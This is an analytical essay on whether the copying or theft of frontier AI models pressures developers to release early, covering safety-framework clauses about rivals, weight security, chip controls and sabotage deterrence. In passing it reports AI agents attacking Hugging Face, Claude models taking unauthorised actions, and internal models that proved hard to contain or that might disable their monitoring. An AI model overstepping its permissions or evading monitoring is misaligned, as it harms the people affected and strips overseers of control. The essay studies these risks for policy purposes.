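Suppose each side's deployment has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, but each side thinks its own risk is 10% and the other's is 25%. Each also believes that deploying would halve the other's risk. Given these beliefs, each should deploy if its own risk is below about 14%. Both think they are under that threshold, so both deploy. With the true risks, the threshold would have been about 8%, and neither should have deployed. The total risk of catastrophe is about 28% if the deployments don't reduce each other's risk, and about 14% if each halves the other's. It would have been zero if both had waited.

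Yudkowsky's warning about builders who "push too fast too early" applies to both the developer and the thief. A developer that announces it will deploy early if anyone steals its model may make the thief hurry too, because the thief knows it has less time.

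## How AI companies have responded to rivals with copied capabilities

No AI company seems to have said publicly that it released a model early because someone had copied its work. The nearest cases followed the leak of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and the release of DeepSeek's R1 in 2025. In both, the effect of copying is hard to separate from ordinary competition, since AI companies were already rushing to beat one another. Good evidence would be a company's statement that it changed an existing plan because of the copy, rather than just the arrival of a strong competitor.

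### Meta after the LLaMA leak

Less than five months after the LLaMA leak, Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for anyone to download. The leak could plausibly have led to this release, since the LLaMA files were already public, no disaster had followed, and outside programmers had started improving the model for free. In a memo that leaked that May, a Google engineer called Meta the one clear winner from the episode.

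The leak of the first LLaMA's weights can't have been the reason Meta built Llama 2, because Meta started training Llama 2 in January 2023, according to the documentation published with the model, and did not announce the first LLaMA until February. The leak may have influenced the decision to publish Llama 2, but Meta had already published the weights of another language model, OPT, in 2022. Meta did not drop safeguards either, and it gave the chat version of Llama 2 safety training that the original LLaMA never had, although anyone with the weights could remove it.

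In a July 2024 essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited the risk of theft in defending the open publication of models. He argued that closing models would not keep them from China, because "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy" and most technology companies were poorly protected against it. He expected that a few big companies and America's adversaries would end up with the closed models, while start-ups and universities would not have access to them.

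Zuckerberg's argument is probably the clearest case of a company leader using expected theft to justify a looser release. Its weakness is that publishing a model puts it in far more hands than a theft does. He also gave commercial reasons. Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system, and selling access to models wasn't its business. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published as AI approached superintelligence, so he evidently did not think the expectation of theft settled whether to publish.

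### OpenAI after DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it impressive for the price and welcomed the new competitor. He added, "we will pull up some releases", openly admitting that a rival's model had changed OpenAI's schedule. Altman didn't mention copying, and would presumably have reacted the same way if DeepSeek had built R1 without help from OpenAI's models.

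It is less clear which releases OpenAI moved up. It released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on schedule on 31 January, four days after the remark. Altman had said on 17 January, before R1 was out, that o3-mini would come in about two weeks. OpenAI's research agent, Deep Research, followed on 2 February. It may have come early, but OpenAI had not announced a release date to compare it with.

R1 probably had more effect on what OpenAI published. DeepSeek had published R1's weights, and on 31 January Altman wrote on Reddit that he thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source. In March he announced that OpenAI would release a model with public weights. He then postponed it twice, the second time for more safety tests, noting that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out. Even if R1 pushed OpenAI to publish weights, the company still ran the tests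 before it released the gpt-oss models in August.

Those tests show how a copied model can influence a release even when the developer isn't rushing. OpenAI's researchers trained a version of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. This version did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, and at most slightly better in biology than the best models whose weights were already public. The researchers wrote that these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. The public models they used for comparison included DeepSeek's R1, and in their September 2026 advisory the US agencies accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. If the agencies are right, copying from OpenAI had helped improve the models that were already public, which made OpenAI's own release look less risky.

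Anthropic reacted to DeepSeek differently. Dario Amodei wrote at the time that its releases made export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago", a line ChinaTalk quoted in an interview with him. He told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could make models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company now could too. So he regarded DeepSeek as a serious new competitor, but his public response was to ask the government to slow it down.

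Companies have responded to distillation mostly by tightening access. OpenAI complained to Congress, and Anthropic closed accounts. In September 2025 Anthropic also stopped selling to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they are based, partly because they could distil Claude. These restrictions are extra safeguards, which is the opposite of what the scenario predicts. They cost a company some sales but don't delay its next model.

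### Shorter safety tests

In April 2025, less than three months after Altman's remark, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to check new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. The Decoder noted the reports when OpenAI updated its safety rules a few days later. Competition from DeepSeek may have contributed to the shorter testing periods, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

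Safety tests were already getting shorter before R1, however. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI's staff had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week to meet a launch date in May of that year, eight months before R1 was released. OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, which looks like ordinary competition between two American companies. OpenAI was automating more of its testing, so a shorter test was not necessarily a worse one, but a week leaves little time to investigate an unexpected result.

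### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners through Project Glasswing. By the start of July it had released Claude Fable 5, which The Decoder described as the first public model in the Mythos class. The partners therefore had about three months' head start on fixing security flaws.

Copying is an unlikely reason for the wider release, given the order of events. In May Anthropic still estimated that the best American models were at least several months ahead of the Chinese ones, and US officials accuse Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 itself, which it could do only once it had access. A simpler explanation is commercial. Anthropic had filed a draft for its stock market listing in early June, and a company about to sell shares has a strong reason to put its best model on sale.

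If anything, the episode shows why a developer worried about copying might release later. Outsiders can't send millions of questions to a model that only a few vetted partners can use.

### Rules that depend on what rivals do

Several companies have written the lesser-risk argument into their safety rules. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve developers published *frontier safety frameworks*, which describe how they will test and protect their most capable models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve against 65 criteria drawn mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores cover only written promises, so a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests.

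OpenAI's rule is the most explicit. In April 2025 the company reserved the right to change its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". To do so, OpenAI would have to first confirm that the situation had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The framework also covers a rival that has developed such a system without releasing it. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the rule, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

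This rule seems to have remained in force through most of 2026. In May OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the framework after the Hugging Face breach, according to Constantin (2026), but it still used the framework in September to judge its model Astra. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any adjustment under the rule, and has presumably never made one, because the rule requires an announcement.

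Anthropic has changed its rule twice. Its first policy, in September 2023, allowed for an extreme emergency in which "a clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. If Anthropic's own AI could help prevent the catastrophe, the company might substantially loosen its restrictions, but only after consulting governments. This is the closest any published rule has come to Yudkowsky's scenario.

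Under a lower bar set in October 2024, Anthropic might reduce its safeguards if another actor reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections. It reasoned that in such a case "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It promised that it would then acknowledge the total risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to act.

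Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. The policy no longer needs a special exception for careless rivals, because its general commitments now take rivals' behaviour into account. Time magazine reported that the company still promises to delay development if its leaders believe both that Anthropic leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. A theft could quickly end that lead, in which case the first condition would no longer be met.

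Google DeepMind wrote in early 2025 that its use of some safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 of its framework went further and let the company justify a deployment by how little risk it adds compared with competitors. Meta's strictest threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a particular threat, so it doesn't apply if other tools would do as well. Stelling and colleagues don't mention xAI in their discussion of clauses about rivals, but between February and August 2025 xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout a series of commitments, which lets it forgo those measures whatever its rivals do.

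| Framework | What can lower the bar | What the company must disclose | Would a secret stolen copy count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival developer has a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | The adjustment, and evidence that its own safeguards are still stronger | Doubtful |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Another actor reaches a dangerous level without equivalent safeguards | The total risk from AI, its own included | Probably, if Anthropic knew of it |
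| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Its own judgement of the risk and of its place in the race | Its reasoning, in regular risk reports | It could affect that judgement |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | The release adds little risk compared with competitors | Nothing specific | Probably not |
| Meta, 2025 | The model doesn't uniquely enable a threat | Basic information about the model | Probably not |
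| xAI, August 2025 | Its own discretion | Nothing specific | Not addressed |

The last column is an interpretation, since none of these companies seems to have written a rule about stolen copies. OpenAI's rule refers to another "developer", and a spy agency running someone else's model arguably isn't one. Google DeepMind compares its models with "widely available" ones, but a secret copy is available only to the thief.

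Disclosure is a bigger obstacle. To use its rule after a theft, OpenAI would have to confirm what a foreign intelligence service was doing with the model and then announce that it was lowering its own safeguards. It might not want customers to know about the theft, and the US government might not want the thief to know that it had been discovered. The disclosure requirement makes the rule hard to abuse, since the company can't quietly weaken its safeguards and cite secret intelligence as the reason. But if OpenAI needed to respond to a secret copy, it would have to choose between breaking its rule and revealing what it knew.

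A distilled model fits the rules much better, because another developer made it and usually sells it openly or publishes its weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is an obvious candidate, since it attempted cyberattacks when government testers asked it to, despite its safeguards. But K3 was much worse at hacking than the leading American models, so developers could not have used it to justify weaker safeguards on the abilities it lacked.

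### How small increases add up

These rules mostly rely on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. This is sensible for a single decision. If a criminal can already download a model that writes working malware, releasing a second model that is no better at it adds little danger, and strict safeguards on the second model protect few people.

The same reasoning becomes a problem when many companies use it one after another. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in a given year is 1%, and each new release raises the current risk by a tenth. Every company can truthfully say that its own release makes only a small difference, even though the increases compound.

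| Releases so far | Yearly risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% |
| 1 | 1.10% |
| 2 | 1.21% |
| 4 | 1.46% |
| 8 | 2.14% |

After eight releases the risk has more than doubled (1.1⁸ is about 2.14), although no single release added more than 0.2 percentage points. The ratchet objection is that each release raises the baseline for the next company, so the standard can keep weakening without any company making a large increase. A fixed limit on total risk would stop this. If the companies had agreed never to let the risk rise more than 50% above its starting point, the fifth release would have broken the limit.

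OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the careless rival would still let it weaken its safeguards considerably. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's blocked 50%, OpenAI could cut its own figure to 51% and remain the more protective of the two, but it would let through 49 times as many dangerous requests as before. The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase would presumably forbid this, unless OpenAI decided that everyone making those requests would otherwise use the rival's model. How far OpenAI could weaken its safeguards therefore depends almost entirely on its own estimate of what its users would do without it.

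Copying speeds up the cycle in which each release makes the next one easier to justify. When a company distils a leading model, the background risk from models already available rises because of the leader's own earlier work. Even if every company acts in good faith, the leader can then cite that higher risk when it judges its next release.

### The companies' defence

The companies' best argument is that a fixed standard may hurt a company that keeps it without making anyone safer. Stelling and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argued in 2025 that static thresholds could disadvantage a developer if its competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. Anthropic made a similar case for its new policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the main justification as a collective action problem, in which the risk of catastrophe depends on what all the leading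 developers do, so a company that slows down alone falls behind while the danger remains.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the thinking behind Anthropic's change, adds that such policies never depended on ironclad promises. The hope was that if enough developers adopted a precaution voluntarily, governments would find it easier to require it of everybody. On this view, little is lost when a company drops a promise that no other company would keep.

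This argument has some merit. It might justify releasing a model that matches what rivals already offer, but it can't justify releasing a more capable one, because that would raise the background risk. The companies making the argument are usually ahead of their rivals, so it justifies less than they need it to.

Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's long public explanation of its changes with the changes that xAI and Google DeepMind made without clear justification. Without an explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether a company is correcting a mistake or weakening a commitment. The law may now also encourage vague commitments. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own published framework, so a company that writes "may" instead of "will" reduces its legal exposure.

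### Does a close race discourage caution?

In a May 2026 paper on competition with China, Anthropic wrote that if Chinese companies were level with American ones or close behind, firms in both countries would probably feel more pressure to release models faster, "without taking prudent pre-deployment safety measures". It also expected governments to become reluctant to regulate. To prevent this, it recommended an American lead of 12 to 24 months, protected by tighter export controls and action against distillation.

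The prediction is consistent with the simple race model, in which safety falls as the lead shrinks. However, Anthropic offered no example of a company that had cut its safeguards for this reason, and it would benefit commercially from the policies it recommended.

OpenAI's response doesn't fit very well with the prediction that copying by rivals pushes developers to release too early. Moonshot released K3 in July, bringing a Chinese model closer to the leaders, and US officials accused it of copying. In August OpenAI announced that it was slowing its development so that safety work could keep up. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons, neither related to a foreign rival: its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and early signs that Astra might reach the framework's highest level of hacking ability. Constantin reported the company's estimate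 that its new monitoring required about 20% extra computing power, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) says the company also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that when the company concluded in September that Astra had reached that level, it required stronger safeguards for the release.

Anthropic also paused some training after Claude models took unauthorised actions. It moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and they could return only when their work met set security criteria. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the two companies were slowing or pausing some work, but neither was stopping. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these temporary changes were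 a good first step, but he wanted pacing that outsiders could predict and verify.

On 12 September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. Anthropic committed on its own to only one of the three steps in his plan, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The other two were limits on the pace of progress, agreed among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that leaders of other large AI companies soon backed the call.

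A company can therefore slow down in a close race if it is worried enough about its own models. But these slowdowns might have lasted longer with a bigger lead. Amodei argued for coordination so that developers could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". OpenAI likewise argued that a lab holding back alone can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

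The competitors they had in mind were mostly American. Amodei wrote in November that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Even if the United States got the two-year lead over China that Anthropic wanted in May, each company would still have American rivals a few months behind it, and preventing every foreign theft would not reduce the pressure from those rivals.

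### The steps Anthropic took in November

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, contains the best evidence so far of how the fear of theft has affected a developer's schedule. Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the run moved from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was mainly to gain time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident or credible concern about one had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it had to.

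Anthropic expected that someone might try to steal its model, so it slowed down and used the time to make theft harder. That makes sense before a model exists, because better security can still keep it from being stolen. Once a thief has the weights, waiting no longer protects them, and a developer may see a reason to hurry. The scenario conflates these two situations by having developers rush when they only expect a theft.

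Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The wait limits internal deployment, where a company under pressure could most easily cut corners.

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in such a close race. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, estimated how much delay these steps cause.

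| Step | Estimated delay (median) |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait after every advance | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research |
| 60–90-day wait after every advance | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research |

The training delay has little effect in his model because the company's other research continues, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimates for the waiting periods assume that developers apply them throughout the period of rapid progress, and Lifland stresses that the estimate for the longer one is uncertain. Both men could be right, since a company may lose many customers over a six-week delay that hardly affects when dangerous AI arrives.

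Olle Häggström has compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he wrote that Amodei was offering to slow to about 85 km/h, when the driver needs to stop.

Amodei continues to reject a full stop to AI development, and China is one of his main reasons. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". On 6 December he said that the United States should pause only as part of a global pause that included China. He thought such a pause was very unlikely but worth trying for, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026).

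Yet Amodei also denied that Anthropic's strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", which is close to a definition of the lesser-risk argument. He says the strategy is to show that responsible practices are possible and so push competitors to copy them. The two positions are compatible if the American lead is big enough to allow some caution. Amodei thinks it is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but considers Anthropic's precautions badly inadequate. If China stole a current model and the lead vanished, Amodei would have to decide which position mattered more, and he hasn't said how he would choose.

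### Models that staff don't want to release

By late November, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Mills (2026) reported this in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the models were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

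The sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. But neither company disputed the main point. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

If the report is right, both companies were holding back their best models while competing closely with each other, which suggests that a close race doesn't always force early release. But commercial pressure remained. Several employees thought their executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and people who knew the possible consequences of releasing these models feared that the executives would put profits first.

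Withholding a model from the public also leaves much of the danger in place. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on unreleased models, and Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A company can still use an unreleased model to build its successor, out of public view and as fast as it likes. The model also remains a tempting target for theft.

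## Ways to reduce the pressure

Governments and companies can try to prevent copying, limit what the holder of a copy can do, give the holder reasons to be careful, or make it easier for the developer to delay release. Some of these measures stop working once the model has been copied. For example, better security doesn't recover stolen files, but fixing the software flaws that a stolen model could find still helps.

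### Keeping copies from getting out

A developer probably needs several years to reach SL5, the RAND security level that would keep out the most capable states, so it has to start early enough to finish before it has a model those states are desperate to steal. RAND's researchers wrote in 2024 that some of the necessary hardware still needed research. Some of the experts they interviewed thought SL3 measures could stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the best intelligence services.

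*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports what more than 20 experts and leaders in industry and government thought would do most for AI security. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first in importance. Among hardware for protecting weights, confidential computing came fourth and a tamper-proof weight module came eighth. Several co-authors work for Irregular, a company that tests AI developers' security, so they have an interest in the paper's calls for more testing and auditing, though this has less bearing on the hardware rankings.

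Ordinary encryption protects model weights on a disk, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder who controls the machine can then read them from memory. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside a protected part of the processor, after a check confirms what software is running there. A weight module would be a separate device that holds the weights and outputs only the model's answers. Either could still fail if the chip had a flaw or an insider approved the wrong software.

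A developer can also limit how much data leaves the machines. Kimi K3's files come to about 1,560 GB, so a thief who could copy out only 10 GB a day would need 156 days to take them all. This limit doesn't stop an intruder from sending data in, so someone who can't steal a model might still corrupt the data that trains its monitoring system.

Strict security slows research. Staff have to wait for approvals, fewer of them can use the newest model, and they can discuss less with colleagues. Safety research may suffer most, because much of it involves running many different experiments on the most powerful model available. Suppose security slows a company's progress by 10%, delaying it by 1.2 months a year, and a theft would erase a seven-month lead. The security is worth having for the sake of the lead alone if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by more than 17 percentage points (1.2 ÷ 7).

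A company may see little reason to pay for protecting its model from a foreign spy agency, which is unlikely to take its customers. That is a good argument for public funding, and Gekker and colleagues recommend public investment in measures that companies can't justify commercially.

Keeping research secret protects a developer's training methods, though not its weights. It also prevents outsiders from checking the work and other developers from learning from it. Amodei wants competitors to adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and full secrecy would prevent that. A developer could publish only its safety methods, but training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes the model more useful to a spy.

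Developers can make distillation harder by checking who their customers are, looking for accounts that act together, and hiding the model's reasoning. These measures also affect honest customers, who go through more checks and can't see how the model reached an answer. One company's restrictions do little if the copier can go to a competitor. Chhabra (2025), of Anthropic, told a Senate committee that no other leading developer had matched the company's ban on Chinese-owned customers. Anthropic's later accusation against Alibaba suggests that fake accounts remain a problem even under a strict rule.

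Shutting out a copier after it has distilled a model keeps it from learning from the next release, but its own model retains what it has already learned. Better security after a theft has the same limited value, because the thief keeps an ageing model but may not get its successor.

### Limiting what a copy-holder can run

Export controls still work after a theft, because a thief needs chips to use what it stole. Chhabra called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor that the United States could control. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China either, to crack down on smuggling, and to stop Chinese companies from remotely using data centres abroad. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei now backs three bills on the subject, including the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location.

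One way to check a chip's location is to time a signal. A server in a known place sends the chip a coded message, and the chip sends back a signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within four milliseconds must come from less than about 600 km away. If a chip were moved from Malaysia to China, its reply would arrive too late. But the check wouldn't detect a Chinese customer renting a chip that is still in Malaysia.

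Chip controls limit AI research with a copied model much more than they limit a hacking campaign, which needs few chips. They may also make copying more attractive, since a company that can't buy enough chips to do its own research has more reason to distil someone else's model.

The main objection to controls is that they make the rivalry more bitter. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said Amodei wanted China's cooperation in slowing AI while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also links the controls to the view that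 AI is a contest only one country can win.

Xiang has a point, since the same essay calls for both. The simple race model shows when the resentment would matter. There, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1, so controls help only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
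|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Controls that cause a little resentment | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 27% |
| Controls that cause a lot | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 50% |

Nobody has measured enmity between the two governments in this sense, and a hostile press statement is weak evidence of how either would act in a crisis. The dispute hasn't prevented all cooperation. In his November essay, Amodei praises the White House for taking steps to set up a hotline with China to report AI incidents.

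### Giving the copy-holder reasons to be careful

A state that has copied a model may not use it, or may run it only in a sealed environment, if it fears losing control of it. Persuading a state of this danger takes little effort, and Chinese officials already write about it. Persuasion works best with specific evidence. If OpenAI found that a model sometimes disabled its monitoring, it could show a government that had stolen the weights how to reproduce the fault, and the government could test its own copy.

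But the warning would reveal that OpenAI knew about the theft, and it might teach the thief how to attack OpenAI's own systems, which run the same model. The thief might also suspect a trick, as Beria did with some of the early atomic intelligence. And a warning does nothing about misuse, since a state that wants to break into foreign networks isn't worried by evidence that the model is good at it.

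Developers could also share safety methods, such as ways to monitor an agent or test whether a model is deceiving its users. This could help a great deal after a theft, because the thief has the model without the staff who understand it. But a government that feels safer may be more willing to run the model. If there is a 25% chance that it runs the copy and a 40% chance that doing so ends in catastrophe, the overall risk is 10%. If shared methods halve the danger to 20% but double the chance of use to 50%, the risk is still 10%. Sharing lowers the overall risk only if it cuts the danger by a larger factor than it raises the chance of use. Monitoring tools that also reveal a model's faults might both reduce the danger and make the government less willing to run the model.

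### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a harsher way to discourage states from racing to build superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything. They expect a country to sabotage a rival's project if the rival gets close, instead of waiting to be dominated. If every major power expects this, none gains much by racing. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

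MAIM only loosely resembles nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of revenge after an attack. MAIM is a threat to stop a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that it can therefore work even if the victim never learns who was responsible, and they compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

Countries would first spy on one another's AI projects. A state that saw something alarming would start with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, and could escalate to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres. To keep this from becoming a general war, governments would agree on what each step meant, build data centres away from cities, and distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. Inspections and other checks could gradually replace spying.

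The clearest trigger would be what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human involvement. Hendrycks and Khoja think such projects would be easy to attack because their data centres are huge, give off a lot of heat and are hard to put underground, and their chips depend on fragile supply chains.

If this worked, a developer would have less reason to rush, because a hurried bid for superintelligence would invite sabotage. Critics doubt it would work, first because such a bid would be hard to detect. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centres are poor measures of progress because a better algorithm can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials in January 2025. Arnold also thinks a breakthrough could come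 too fast for spies to notice, and that work spread over many laboratories is hard to follow.

False alarms could be common even with good spies. Suppose a country has 20 large AI projects and one of them is a bid for superintelligence. Its rival's spies recognise the bid 90% of the time and wrongly flag each of the other projects 10% of the time. On average they raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two-thirds of their alarms are false.

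Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would improve that information. They also say that in most projections an intelligence recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. The first reply is fair but incomplete, because a government with an official doctrine of sabotage, and units trained to carry it out, may be quicker to act on a false alarm.

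Arnold also argues that spies good enough to watch a rival's project can probably steal from it. A policy that tolerates spying for the sake of deterrence may therefore lead to the thefts that developers fear.

The threshold is also hard to define. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that deterrence needs red lines that outsiders can monitor, along with the ability and the will to carry out the threat. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an older proposal to bomb data centres that break a treaty assumes there is some level of progress that other countries can detect and stop in time. Full automation of AI research may not provide such a threshold. Amodei describes AI's role in research as a broad spectrum, from writing code that filters data to building a successor with no human involved, and developers are already well along it.

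Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can be vague and still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. This is some evidence for their view, but governments have had decades to learn how others react to attacks on power stations, and they have no such experience with AI research.

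It is also unclear whether anyone would carry out the threat. Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that for the threat to work, every side must believe that superintelligence is near, that its rivals believe this too, and that they will act. Preventive attacks have been rare, and North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly judged that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Mowshowitz also doubts that delaying a project by a few months through sabotage would achieve much. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, question whether a country could gain a decisive advantage when the United States and China are only months apart.

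The victim of an attack might retaliate, and the conflict could spread far beyond AI. Hendrycks and Khoja say the race itself creates this danger. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that escalation becomes more likely under either course. It adds that deterrence would probably be temporary, because better chips and algorithms would make dangerous projects smaller and easier to hide.

MAIM is hard to combine with weight security. Deterrence requires projects that rivals can see and damage, and Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening them so much that it looks like an escalation. They suggest that Russia, which has a weak AI industry, might prefer war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their best models. A developer could in principle protect its weights while leaving its power supply exposed, but a foreign government might not distinguish this from hardening the whole project.

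Sabotage is a poor remedy once a state has a copy of the model. Nobody can be sure of destroying every copy of a file, and a few dozen chips in an ordinary server room look like any other computers. The threat of sabotage might still discourage the state from moving the model to a huge data centre and using it to automate AI research.

### Rules for every developer at home

Much of the pressure on American companies comes from other American companies. A law that binds all of them would let each company take more time without falling behind its domestic competitors. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

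His November essay goes further and would require companies to assess the risks, including security risks, whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the model, and outside evaluators would work inside the company. The government could block a release or stop internal use or training. Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, describes this as close to a licence to train.

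Evaluators can't achieve much without such powers. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) criticised Amodei's September essay for comparing voluntary monitors to bank supervisors, who have influence because the government can impose serious penalties. The November plan partly addresses this criticism. OpenAI published its own call for shared limits on the same day, but Parekh notes that it included no government role or means of enforcement.

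Amodei's proposed waiting period would apply to any model significantly more capable than its predecessors. For an initial 60 to 90 days, the developer couldn't use the model to make future models more capable, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a version for itself that lets staff use the new model for safety and security work during the wait, so they have time to study it before using it to help build more capable models.

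Each new generation adds another wait, so the total waiting time depends on the number of generations. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would then add up to 12 weeks, and a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. The actual delay to research would be shorter, because developers could still use older models during each wait. This is one reason Lifland estimated a delay of only about two months to the full automation of AI research. He expects a longer delay, of three and a half to five months, to the point when AI can do nearly all white-collar work.

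Amodei prefers to block models that reach dangerous capabilities without matching improvements in safety, because this rewards a company for making its model safer. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei's approach requires someone to judge whether a model is safe enough, and Lifland thinks researchers don't yet know how to do this without constant disputes. A limit on computing power is easier to check, though it slows careful and careless companies alike. Lifland still supports giving the government power to block models, since he trusts companies' own judgement even less.

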